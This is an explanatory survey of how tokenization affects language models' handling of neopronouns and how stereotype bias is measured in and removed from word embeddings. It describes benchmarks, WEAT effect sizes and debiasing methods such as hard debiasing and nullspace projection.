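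Tuning can change the whole model or only the embedding layer. The argument for tuning only the embedding layer is that the later layers can already process English pronouns. If those layers stay fixed, training only has to adjust the new vectors until the layers process them as pronouns too. Tuning only the embedding layer also takes less computation.

The main experiment used a 70-million-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models by the research group EleutherAI, and swapped the pronouns in 10% of the data.

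| Tokens for "xe" and its forms | Part of the model tuned | Correct use of "xe" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 0.7% |
| Ordinary | Whole model | 14.5% |
| New | Whole model | 37.8% |
| New | Embedding layer only | 53.6% |

Only the step from 14.5% to 37.8% isolates the tokenizer's effect. Both models were tuned the same way on the same biographies, and they differ in whether the "xe" forms have their own tokens. The rise from 0.7% to 14.5% comes from the new data. The last step, to 53.6%, keeps the same tokens but changes which parameters are tuned. The full rise from 0.7% to 53.6% therefore combines the effects of all three changes and can't be credited to the tokenizer alone.

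Even the 23-point difference between 14.5% and 37.8% may not mean that the model got better at using "xe" for the right people, since it may have become more likely to use "xe" for anyone. Lesci and colleagues found that a word becomes more probable when it has its own token, but the effect is much smaller in larger models. That is a reason to expect new tokens to help less in today's larger models.

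Accuracy on "he" fell from 96.8% to 85.0% in the embedding-only version, which partly fits the second explanation. The probabilities of all tokens add up to 1, so a model that gives "xe" more probability everywhere has less left for "he". A developer would have to decide whether that loss is acceptable, given that far more people use "he". Accuracy on "xe" is also still 31 points lower than on "he".

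The fix did little to improve the model's grammar. On a separate measure, the model still made case errors about 60% of the time, using the right pronoun in the wrong form, as in "I called xe" instead of "I called xem".

Ovalle and colleagues varied the share of swapped data from 10% to 50% and tested models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They tuned for only one family of pronouns, so it is uncertain how well several new families would work in the same vocabulary, where the model would also have to distinguish "xe", "ze" and "ey".

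A narrower kind of tuning, which trains only the vectors of the new tokens and freezes everything else, might protect "he". The vector for "he" would stay the same, though adding "xe" could still lower the probability of "he". *Grounded Token Initialization for New Vocabulary in LMs for Generative Recommendation* (2026) cites two systems that were tuned this way: ToolkenGPT, whose new tokens stood for software tools, and Yo'LLaVA, whose new tokens stood for visual concepts.

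### Newer models without added tokens

Large commercial models have since closed most of this gap in the easiest setting. *MISGENDERED*, a 2023 benchmark, states a person's pronouns and then asks the model to fill a blank in a sentence about that person. The models of the time were right for 75.9% of blanks with "he" or "she", 31.0% with "they" and 7.6% with neopronouns. Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Do They Understand Them?*, repeated the test in July 2025 with five newer models:

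| Model | "he" | "they" | "xe" | "xe", after a few examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 98.2% | 96.1% | 98.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2% | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% | 94.2% | 71.5% | 97.7% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% | 64.4% | 55.7% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% | 24.0% | 46.5% | 92.6% |

DeepSeek-V3 did better on "xe" than on "he", so neopronouns can hardly explain its low scores. It probably wasn't doing the task as intended, and a few worked examples in the prompt mostly fixed that. Qwen2.5-72B has about 50 times as many parameters as the largest model that Ovalle and colleagues tuned, but without examples it was still 16 points worse on "xe" than on "he", so size alone doesn't seem to be enough to remove the gap. Worked examples closed that gap too. Adding them takes a few lines of text, while adding new tokens requires access to the model's parameters.

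The newer models also have different tokenizers, which may keep some of these forms whole, so their results do not show that splitting never mattered much. "Xe" is also the Vietnamese word for "vehicle", so a large multilingual vocabulary may well contain it by accident. The results for another neopronoun, "e", suggest that having a token is not enough. No tokenizer can split a single letter, yet Qwen2.5-72B scored 64.9% on the "e" family (e, em, es, ems, emself), lower than on any of the other ten pronouns. An existing token for "e" also represents the letter in all its other uses, unlike a token added only for the pronoun.

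Models still choose the right pronoun family more reliably than the right grammatical form. Across all pronouns, Qwen2.5-72B filled 98.7% of subject blanks correctly but only 57.2% of reflexive ones ("himself", "xemself"). GPT-4o filled 90.4% of the reflexive blanks correctly.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what a prompt asks, probably explains a good part of the progress. *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) compared six open models before and after training on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning. Although most of those answers concerned mathematics, code and logic, accuracy on six pronoun tests rose by 31% in relative terms. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which had no instruction tuning before, gained 68%, while the 70-billion-parameter one, which already had it, got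 worse at filling in pronouns on *MISGENDERED*.

One of the retrained models had to complete a request to lend money to Elijah, whose pronouns are ae/aer/aer. It wrote that it was not very familiar with these pronouns, compared them with "he" and "him", and chose "aer" as the object form. Evidently, a model can work out a grammatical form from a list in the prompt, regardless of how its tokenizer handles "aer". However, a model's written reasoning does not always accurately describe how it reached its answer.

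### Longer texts and second people

Filling a blank right after a pronoun declaration is mostly a copying task. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) instead had 22 models continue texts that already used one of 11 pronoun families, and checked whether the models kept using it. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest average accuracy at 75%, followed by GPT-4o at 73%. GPT-2 scored 22%. Not all of the shortfall is misgendering, because some continuations contain no pronoun, including almost half of those by Gemini 1.5 Pro.

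No model in that study produced a neopronoun unless the prompt had used one. This seems harmless in an English sentence about an unknown friend, since nobody can guess a stranger's neopronoun and "they" is available. It is a clearer failure in German, where the noun can signal that neither "er" (he) nor "sie" (she) fits. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tested seven models on sentences with gender-neutral nouns such as "Tierarzt\*in" (vet). The models almost never chose the neopronouns "xier" or "en" on their own, but could reproduce them once an earlier sentence had used them.

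Mentioning a second person causes far more trouble. In one of Gautam's tests, a bartender uses "xem", a customer uses "her", and the model has to refer to the bartender again. Even after the extra training, most models did only slightly better than choosing randomly between the two pronouns. In German, adding a second person also sharply reduced accuracy for every pronoun, and in the great majority of errors the model used the other person's pronoun.

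Giving rare pronouns their own tokens can't fix this, because models make the same mistake with pronouns that are already single tokens. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in open models, using only "he", "she" and "they". They swapped parts of a model's hidden states between runs on two different sentences and checked whether its choice of pronoun changed. They found three competing influences: the pronoun the text has tied to the person, the most recent pronoun, and the pronoun that is stereotypical for the job. A combination of the three predicted between 91% and 99.5% of the models' choices. Giving "xe" its own token would improve its chances of being chosen, but the most recent pronoun and the stereotype would still influence the choice as much as before.

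Trinley and colleagues, citing Ovalle and colleagues, left out "xe" because tokenizers rarely keep neopronouns whole. *ProText* (2026), a benchmark for misgendering in longer texts, left out neopronouns because models still had so much trouble with "they". Some of the more realistic tests therefore omit the people whom models serve worst. The newest model in the neopronoun tests above, Claude 4 Sonnet, dates from May 2025, so later models may do better when a text mentions two people.

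Accurate pronoun use is also weak evidence that a model avoids stereotypes. In the study by Shan and colleagues, Claude 4 Sonnet had the best pronoun accuracy but did poorly on the test of stereotypical associations. When a prompt described a friend only by occupation, 72% of the model's pronouns were "she" and 2% were "they".

### Names and dialect words

Pronouns are unusually well suited to adding tokens one at a time, because there are few of them and a program can swap one for another in almost any sentence. The eight neopronoun families in Tang and colleagues' test have at most 40 forms in total.

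First names are far more numerous than pronouns. In a model with 4,096 numbers per vector, tokens for the nearly 500,000 names on Nayeem and Rafiei's list would add about 2 billion parameters to the input table, and another 2 billion if the model keeps separate output vectors. A developer could add just the most common names of poorly served groups, but would have to choose a cutoff, and the rarest names would still be split.

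The new vectors also need good starting values, and methods for choosing them have improved since Ovalle and colleagues used random ones. *Token Distillation* (2025) runs the model on a sentence with the word split as usual and records the hidden states. It then adjusts a single new vector until the model produces nearly the same hidden states with the word whole. This is quick, but it copies whatever the model already associates with the word. If a model associates "Nichelle" with "violent" when the name is split into three tokens, a successful copy will preserve that association in the new token. The method also helps little with "xe" if the model has learned almost nothing about the pronoun.

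Many names may not need their own tokens. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) found that models put split words back together in their early layers. One model received "Layla" as "L", "ay" and "la", had joined the first two pieces by the first layer, and had formed a representation of the whole name by the fifth. The paper's method builds a new token's vector from the hidden state at the layer where the whole word is represented. This works for words the model has already learned in pieces, and saves tokens on them, but a name that the model has hardly ever seen has no such layer. The job titles that Eluz and colleagues tested, which did not benefit consistently from new tokens, were probably also words that the models had already learned.

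Developers can add tokens in bulk for a whole language. In *Beyond Initialization Loss*, Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) compared more than 20 ways to set the starting vectors for new Hindi tokens in a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model. Building each vector from the vectors of the pieces the word used to be split into worked best. With their full procedure, the model needed less than a sixth of the training steps to predict text as well as one whose new vectors all started at the vocabulary's average. The best starting values differed between input and output vectors, which matters for pronouns too, since a model has to both read and write them.

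New tokens would help dialect words less than they would help rare pronouns or Hindi, because tokenizers split African American English only slightly more than the standard dialect. A token for "buildin'" would reduce the compute needed to process that word and make it easier for a model to write. But dialects also differ in much of their grammar. In "she been finished", for example, every word is common and most likely has a token already.

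## Tests for stereotypes in word embeddings

A word with its own token can still have a vector that associates it with a stereotype. Researchers first measured these associations in static word embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe, because anyone can download the vectors and compare them.

### Analogies and the gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied a word2vec embedding trained on Google News articles. The difference between two of its vectors often corresponds to a relationship between the words. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector whose nearest other word is "queen". The same arithmetic produces the analogy in the paper's title.

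To see how common such results were, they had a program search for pairs of words x and y that differ in the same direction as "she" and "he":

score(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if |x − y| ≤ 1, otherwise 0

The distance limit keeps out pairs with unrelated meanings. Ten American crowd workers then rated each of 150 pairs. At least five of the ten rated 72 pairs, such as "queen" and "king", as appropriate and 29 pairs, such as "nurse" and "surgeon", as stereotyped.

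One pair like "woman" and "man" is a noisy measure of gender, because "man" is also an exclamation and a verb ("man the station"). Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took the differences within ten pairs, including "she" and "he", "mother" and "father", and "Mary" and "John". They then computed the direction along which these differences vary most, known as the first principal component. This is the gender direction, g. A word's direct bias is how far its vector points along g, and for a list N of words that ought to be neutral, the score is

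DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

where the sum runs over the words w in N. The exponent c sets the strictness. With c = 1 the score is a plain average, and with c = 0 any overlap with g counts as full bias.

For 327 occupations, the score with c = 1 was 0.08. Bolukbasi and colleagues concluded that many occupation words have a substantial gender component. However, a random vector in 300 dimensions would score about 0.05 on average, so the typical occupation is not far above chance.

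The individual words are better evidence. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were closest to "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were closest to "he". The occupations' positions between "she" and "he" correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job is. They also correlated at 0.81 with the positions in a GloVe embedding of web text, so the pattern is not limited to word2vec or to news.

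Gender can also connect two gender-neutral words, which Bolukbasi and colleagues call indirect bias. "Receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", and removing the gender component from both vectors eliminates 67% of its similarity to "softball". For "pitcher", which has a real connection to softball, the figure is −1%.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

Psychologists measure automatic associations with the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can. People are much quicker to label flowers as pleasant and insects as unpleasant than the reverse. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) adapted the test to word vectors in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, using cosine similarity in place of reaction time.

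Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) needs two lists of target words, X and Y, and two lists of attribute words, A and B. The association of a target word w is its average similarity to A minus its average similarity to B:

s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size compares the two target lists:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

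As an example, take "math" and "physics" as X, "poetry" and "dance" as Y, "he" and "man" as A, and "she" and "woman" as B, with these invented cosines:

| | he | man | she | woman | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| math | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| physics | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| poetry | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| dance | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.24 | −0.08 |

For "math", s = 0.28 − 0.18 = 0.10. The science words average 0.06 and the arts words −0.06, a difference of 0.12. The four values of s have a mean of 0, so their standard deviation is

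√((0.10² + 0.02² + 0.04² + 0.08²) / 4) ≈ 0.0678

and d = 0.12 / 0.0678 ≈ 1.77. The maximum is 2. (Some studies divide by 3 instead of 4 under the root, which gives 1.53.)

The effect size measures how cleanly the two lists separate, so it can be high even when the associations are weak. If every s were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.77, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. The effect size also depends only on how the words compare with each other, so adding 0.10 to every s would leave d unchanged, even though all four words, including "dance", would then lean male.

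To check whether a result could be chance, WEAT regroups the target words in every possible way and counts how often the difference is larger than the real one. Four words allow only six groupings. The real one has the largest difference of the six, but a random grouping would achieve that one time in six, so lists this short prove little. Caliskan and colleagues used between 6 and 32 words per list, mostly taken from the psychological studies. They ran ten tests on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, and all ten showed the expected association. Five of them were:

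| Target words | Attribute words | d in people | d in GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| White, Black Americans' names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Math, arts | Male, female words | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science, arts | Male, female words | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The last two columns are not comparable, because one comes from differences between people and the other from differences between words. A higher number for GloVe (1.81) than for people (0.72) therefore does not show that GloVe is more sexist.

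### Tracing a score to newspaper articles

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, worked out which documents in a corpus produce a WEAT score. They define a document's contribution as the score with the document included minus the score without it. Retraining the embedding once per document would take far too long, and random variation between training runs would hide the effect of a single document.

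They estimated the contribution instead. They subtracted one document's counts from the table of neighboring words that GloVe learns from, then calculated how the vectors of the WEAT words in that document would shift if everything else the model had learned stayed fixed. To check the estimates, they removed whole sets of documents and retrained. The predicted and actual changes agreed closely (r² of at least 0.985), although the method underestimated changes large enough to reverse the score.

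In embeddings trained on 20 years of *New York Times* articles, the effect size for science and arts was 1.14. Removing the 0.07% of articles that contributed most to it reversed its sign. Brunet and colleagues also used GloVe to pick the top 10,000 articles, less than 1% of the corpus. Removing these cut the effect size in a word2vec embedding from 1.35 to 0.11. Removing randomly chosen sets of documents changed a score significantly for only two of 36 sets.

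Most of the influential articles had understandable effects on the score. Obituaries of male scientists raised it, as did a list of new members of an academy of sciences, nearly all men. An article about the pay gap in astronomy lowered it. Some influential articles used synonyms instead of the science or arts words on the lists, so a search for "physics" near "he" would have missed them.

Many of the most influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words on their lists. A few articles can shift a rare word's vector a long way, and WEAT gives every word on a list equal weight. Removing those articles may therefore change the score much more than it changes the embedding as a whole, so it doesn't follow that 0.07% of the articles contained most of the newspaper's stereotyping.

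### Do embeddings record associations or amplify them?

Some evidence suggests that embeddings reflect real-world patterns. In the GloVe vectors that Caliskan and colleagues tested, the gender association of 50 occupations correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those jobs in the United States. But a correlation only shows that the occupations are in about the right order. An embedding that exaggerated every gap by the same factor would have the same correlation.

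Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, measured the size of the gaps. They devised a score, the relational inner product association (RIPA), that projects a word's vector onto a difference such as "he" minus "she" without first scaling the word's vector to length 1. Under some assumptions, a perfect word2vec embedding would have a RIPA score proportional to

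log [P(word | near "he") / P(word | near "she")]

which they could also calculate from counts in the corpus. They compared the two values for an embedding of Wikipedia, averaging over ten gender pairs. Negative values are female:

| | Expected from the corpus | In the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| "nurse" | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| "doctor" | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| 68 stereotyped words, average size | 0.253 | 0.450 |
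| 164 words gendered by definition, average size | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| 200 other words, average size | 0.125 | 0.119 |

So the embedding amplified gender in words like "nurse" and "queen" but left most of the vocabulary about as gendered as it was in the text. The result may somewhat overstate the amplification for stereotyped words, because Ethayarajh and colleagues took those words from analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues had found in another embedding, where they were already known to be strongly gendered.

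The amplification probably occurs because embeddings also use indirect evidence from the neighbors that two words share. This can make an embedding a better guide to stereotypes than simple counts. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "male nurse" is several times as common as "female nurse", since writers tend to mention what is unusual, yet the vector for "nurse" is closer to "female". Whether this counts as amplification depends on the baseline, because the embedding exaggerates how often "nurse" appears near female words, but the extra association still comes from the text.

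### Weaknesses of the tests

Analogies are the least reliable of these tests. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) points out that the standard programs for solving them never return a word from the question. Asked "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", they cannot return "doctor", however fair the embedding is. When Nissim and colleagues removed this restriction, the answer was "doctor", and the answer to the well-known "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" changed from "homemaker" to "computer programmer".

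But those answers don't show that the embedding is fair. Without the restriction, "man is to king as woman is to" also returns "king", and accuracy on a standard set of analogies drops from 74% to 21%, because the arithmetic mostly returns the word it started from.

The pair search that Bolukbasi and colleagues used avoids this problem, but its results depend on its settings. For "man" and "doctor", it pairs "woman" with "doctors", "nurse", "midwife" or "gynecologist", among others, depending on the distance limit and the size of the vocabulary. Researchers can also choose which answers to publish. Nissim and colleagues give the example of a 2019 paper by Thomas Manzini and colleagues, which reported that "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". Manzini and colleagues had accidentally run the query backwards and had actually found that "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police".

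WEAT leaves less room for such choices, but somebody still has to pick the words. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared "door" with "curtain" and found that "door" was more male when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both effect sizes were 2, the maximum, because one target word per list always gives 2 or −2, however small the difference. They call both results highly significant, but the p-value is 0 only because two words allow just two groupings and the test counts only groupings that score higher than the real one. The example proves that WEAT can be manipulated with tiny lists, but it doesn't show that the test fails with lists of 25.

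Ethayarajh and colleagues propose RIPA as a replacement, but it also depends on word choice. RIPA needs attribute words in pairs, and *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) notes that "he" and "she" pair up naturally but many other attribute words do not. When words have no natural partner, different pairings can give quite different scores.

Word frequency is a deeper problem because it can produce bias scores where there is no bias. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) trained GloVe and word2vec on English Wikipedia, where "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million. Frequent words tended to score as male, and with GloVe, rare words tended to score as female.

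Valentini and colleagues then randomly shuffled all the words in Wikipedia five times and trained new embeddings. Shuffled text has no stereotypes, since any word is equally likely to stand next to any other, but frequent words still came out male. They also tried a measure based directly on counts, the logarithm of how many times more likely a word is to appear near female words than near male ones. This measure leaned slightly male throughout but showed no clear dependence on frequency. However, it ignores the indirect evidence that embeddings pick up.

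This doesn't invalidate every WEAT result. A shift that affects both target lists equally cancels out, as in the worked example, so the problem should be small when the lists contain equally common words. The test of Black and White Americans' names is more vulnerable to it. Caliskan and colleagues had to drop some Black names that were too rare in the corpus, and the remaining ones may well be rarer than the White names. Ethayarajh and colleagues add that pleasant and unpleasant words, unlike "man" and "woman", have no natural counterparts of similar frequency. However, *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) repeated the test with larger lists of emotional words and again found that White names were more strongly associated with pleasant words, so the result does not depend on one particular list.

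### The Financial Conduct Authority's pilot study

Firms still use word embeddings as a cheaper alternative to large language models. The Financial Conduct Authority, a UK financial regulator, wanted to know how well these tests work. In *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*, published in January 2025, its researchers Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi applied the tests to six embeddings: GloVe, two trained with word2vec's method, and vectors from the language models BERT, SBERT and GPT-2. They looked for bias by gender, ethnicity, age, disability, region and social background.

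The tests gave conflicting results for GPT-2's embedding. It produced only 5 biased answers to 95 analogies, compared with 17 for GloVe, but 88 of its answers made no sense, so it had little opportunity to produce a stereotype. Yet it had the highest average direct bias on ethnicity of the six embeddings.

WEAT found no significant link between men and work or women and family in any of the embeddings, although this was the largest effect in the original study. Dwyer and colleagues suspect that the word lists explain the difference. Caliskan and colleagues had used first names for this test, while the regulator's researchers used words like "he" and "she". *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) had already warned that WEAT's gender tests mix the two kinds of list, which makes their results hard to compare.

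The direct bias measure also had problems. According to the regulator, the gender direction in the original study explained about 60% of the variation between its word pairs. In the pilot, no direction explained more than 40% except in GPT-2, so most directions missed most of what they were supposed to measure. GPT-2's directions were not obviously better, since the words at the extremes of its disability direction included "excavators" and "excited". Part of the problem was that BERT and GPT-2 were designed to process words in context, but the researchers gave them single words.

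Dwyer and colleagues concluded that no single measure captures bias in embeddings. They recommend using several measures and assessing bias in each application. Using several helps only if researchers also find out why the measures disagree. For example, averaging GPT-2's scores would have hidden that it failed the analogy test completely.

### What the tests are still good for

Defenders of the tests mostly value them as a way to study people. Caliskan and colleagues suggest using them to check for a suspected association in text before recruiting volunteers, or to study people who can no longer be tested, such as those of past centuries. Valentini and colleagues cite Garg and colleagues, who found in historical texts that the gender associations of occupations followed the share of women in those jobs over time. This use depends on trends across many words, so one badly chosen word matters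 less, but changes in how often writers use "she" could still distort a comparison between decades.

Text is also an imperfect substitute for a psychological test. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) criticizes WEAT for mixing attitudes people state openly with ones they hold without noticing. Bhatia and Walasek (2023) describe earlier correlations between word vectors and people's implicit attitudes as moderate. They tried to predict those attitudes better by using people's ratings of how positive or negative individual words are.

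*What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) proposes that engineers treat a strong bias in test results as a reason to reject an embedding or watch the finished product closely, while little or no bias suggests that the embedding is safe to use. The conclusion that an embedding is safe is harder to defend, because it assumes that the tests cover the relevant biases and that the scores predict how an application behaves. *A Holistic Indicator of Polarization to Measure Online Sexism* (2024) notes that WEAT is suited to confirming a bias that researchers already suspect. An American expert may not think to test Indian surnames for caste bias, and an embedding could then pass every test while ranking people by caste.

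## Removing gender or race from embeddings, and what remains

Developers can try to remove a stereotype from an embedding by editing the finished vectors or by training new ones differently. Researchers have proposed many such methods since 2016, mostly for gender. Nearly all of them lower the bias scores they target, but researchers dispute whether the vectors still contain the same associations in a form those scores don't detect.

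### Hard debiasing

Bolukbasi and colleagues published a repair called hard debiasing together with their tests. It uses the gender direction g, scaled to length 1. The first step, neutralizing, subtracts the part of a word's vector w that lies along g and stretches the rest back to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|

Afterwards w′ · g = 0, so "nurse" leans neither way along the gender direction.

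Words like "mother" should keep their gender, so the method needs a list of exceptions. Bolukbasi and colleagues chose 218 gender-specific words using dictionary definitions. They then trained a linear classifier on this list to find other gender-specific words among the embedding's three million entries, for a total of 6,449 exceptions.

The second step, equalizing, deals with pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". "Babysit" is much closer to "grandmother", and part of that difference lies outside the gender direction. Equalizing gives both words the same vector except for their gender:

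grandmother′ = ν + √(1 − |ν|²) g

grandfather′ = ν − √(1 − |ν|²) g

Here g points toward the female words, and ν is the average of the two original vectors with its component along g removed. A neutralized word has no component along g, so its similarity to either grandparent is now w′ · ν.

Equalizing can also delete real differences in meaning. To "grandfather" a regulation means to exempt existing cases from it, and "grandmother" has no such use. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offered a version that changes the vectors less, but it removed fewer stereotypes.

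After hard debiasing, crowd workers rated 6% of the 150 best "she–he" analogies as stereotyped, down from 19%. The embedding now completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse". The number of appropriate analogies and the scores on standard word-similarity tests hardly changed. The crowd workers' ratings are better evidence of reduced bias than the direct bias score, which neutralizing sets to zero by construction.

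### Gender in a coordinate of its own

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, raised two objections to hard debiasing. If the classifier puts a word on the wrong list, the method treats that word wrongly, and some fields, such as medicine, need the gender information that neutralizing deletes. Their alternative, GN-GloVe, trains new vectors and collects gender in a single reserved coordinate, which a developer can keep or drop. Training minimizes a sum of three terms:

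J = J(GloVe) + 0.8 J(separate) + 0.8 J(neutral)

The first term is GloVe's usual goal of matching how often words occur together. The second pushes words that are male or female by definition apart in the reserved coordinate. The third applies to all other words and penalizes any gender left in the remaining coordinates:

J(neutral) = Σ (v · w)²

In this sum, w is a neutral word's vector without the reserved coordinate, and v is the average difference between the vectors of male and female words in a list of pairs. The program recalculates v at the start of each pass through the data.

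Occupation words had an average gender component of 0.080 in ordinary GloVe, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 in hard-debiased GloVe, so hard debiasing, the older method, removed more by this measure. GN-GloVe was better at distinguishing definitions from stereotypes. In a test of which of four word pairs best matched "he" and "she", it selected a pair like "waiter" and "waitress" 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the hard-debiased vectors. However, training had used most of these pairs. On 40 questions about two pairs not used in training, the figures were 75% and 25%, a large difference based on very few words.

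### What the gender direction misses

Both methods define bias by a direction in the embedding, and an invented example shows what this can miss. In it, four occupations each have a vector with three coordinates. The first is the word's position along the gender direction, with female as positive. The second is high if the word tends to occur near "gentle" and low if near "tough", and the third rises with pay.

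| | Original vector | After neutralizing |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (5, 4, 1) | (0, 4, 1) |
| receptionist | (6, 4, −1) | (0, 4, −1) |
| surgeon | (−5, −4, 3) | (0, −4, 3) |
| laborer | (−6, −4, −3) | (0, −4, −3) |

The table does not show the vectors being rescaled back to length 1. The gender coordinate is now zero for all four words, but the nearest neighbor of "nurse" is still "receptionist", and the nearest neighbor of "laborer" is still "surgeon". The second coordinate alone sorts the words into the original two groups.

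Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that the same thing happens in real embeddings. They excluded words that are gendered by definition, then used the vectors from before debiasing to pick the 500 most female and 500 most male of the remaining words. A program divided these 1,000 words into two clusters without seeing any labels. In a second test, they trained a nonlinear classifier to recognize the original gender lean of 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. Guessing would be right about half the time in both tests.

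| | Clusters match gender | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 99.9% | 98.25% |
| word2vec, hard-debiased | 92.5% | 88.88% |
| GloVe | 100% | 98.65% |
| GN-GloVe | 85.6% | 96.53% |

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) counted how many of each profession's nearest neighbors had originally leaned male. With the original word2vec vectors, this count had a correlation of 0.747 with the profession's own original gender lean. After hard debiasing, the correlation was still 0.606. For example, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

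Gonen and Goldberg argue that bias is bound to remain after the gender direction is removed, because removing one direction hardly changes how similar most words are to each other. They see the gender direction as a good way to measure a word's gender association, but not as what determines it. They worry about a résumé filter that learns from biased hiring decisions to prefer words typical of men's résumés. Removing the gender direction would not stop such a filter, because it can work without the word "he".

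Their clustering test probably overstates how much stereotyping remains. The most female words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male ones included "rookie" and "training camp". Words about childbirth and words about sport would form separate clusters even in an embedding without stereotypes. The correlation that remains for professions is harder to explain by topic.

### Swapping names in the training text

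Gonen then worked with a Cambridge group on changing the training text instead of the vectors. Their paper, *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay et al., 2019), started from an existing form of counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a copy of the text with 124 pairs of gendered words swapped. One version did not swap words that refer to a named person, so that "Elizabeth" would not be referred to as "he". This can strengthen a stereotype. If the text calls Tom a "successful and powerful executive" and refers to him as "he", the copy keeps the "he", so the association occurs twice in the augmented text.

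Hall Maudslay and colleagues swapped first names too. They took the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender from US Social Security records and paired each with a name of the other gender that was about as common and about as specific to one gender. If a program swapped "James" for a rare name such as "Sybil", "Sybil" would appear mostly in sentences written about men and take over the associations of "James". Instead of duplicating the text, the program used a coin toss to decide whether to make all the swaps in a document or none, which keeps word counts natural.

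One test measured how closely clusters of the most gendered words matched the words' original genders. Name swapping lowered this score by 58% for embeddings of newspaper text and by 39% for embeddings of Wikipedia. Hard debiasing lowered it by only 11% and 1%, even when it used the same 5,000 names, so the longer word list doesn't explain the difference. But on Wikipedia, a nonlinear classifier could still recover the original gender lean of 88.9% of the words.

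Some direct associations also remained. In newspaper text, the WEAT effect size for math and arts fell from 1.32 to −0.19, but for career and family it fell only from 1.74 to 1.45. The smaller drop is surprising because the career test uses first names, which the method swaps.

Swapping also requires sensible pairs, and some words, such as "uterus", have none. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that the existing list pairs "manager" with "manageress". A program that follows this list treats "manager" as a male word, although English speakers now use it for anyone.

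### Repeated projection

With a fixed direction, hard debiasing removes only the gender associations that its designers thought of. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let a program find the directions instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict whether a word leans male or female.
2. Remove the direction v that the classifier uses, by replacing each vector w with w − (w · v) v / |v|².
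3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors, and stop when it does no better than guessing.

The second step uses the same projection as neutralizing, with a learned direction in place of g. In the occupation example, a second round would find and remove the gentle–tough coordinate.

Ravfogel and colleagues, who again included Gonen and Goldberg, ran 35 rounds of removal on GloVe vectors. A linear classifier predicted gender with perfect accuracy before and 49.3% accuracy after. Removing ten learned directions reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions defined by word pairs such as "she" and "he" reduced it only to 80.7%. After all 35 rounds, the clusters that had matched gender perfectly had almost no relation to it (0.31%). The vectors also matched people's judgments of word similarity better than before, so removing 35 directions had not ruined them.

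Two of their results were less encouraging. The correlation between a profession's original lean and that of its neighbors fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. A small neural network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy, although the type of nonlinear classifier Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance. A developer who tried only that classifier would have wrongly concluded that the gender information was gone.

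Other researchers have tried to get the same protection with fewer projections. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) found in *Double-Hard Debias* that word frequency interferes with projection methods, which fits later evidence that frequency distorts bias scores. They removed the influence of frequency and then the gender direction, which reduced bias significantly more than earlier projection methods did on three benchmarks.

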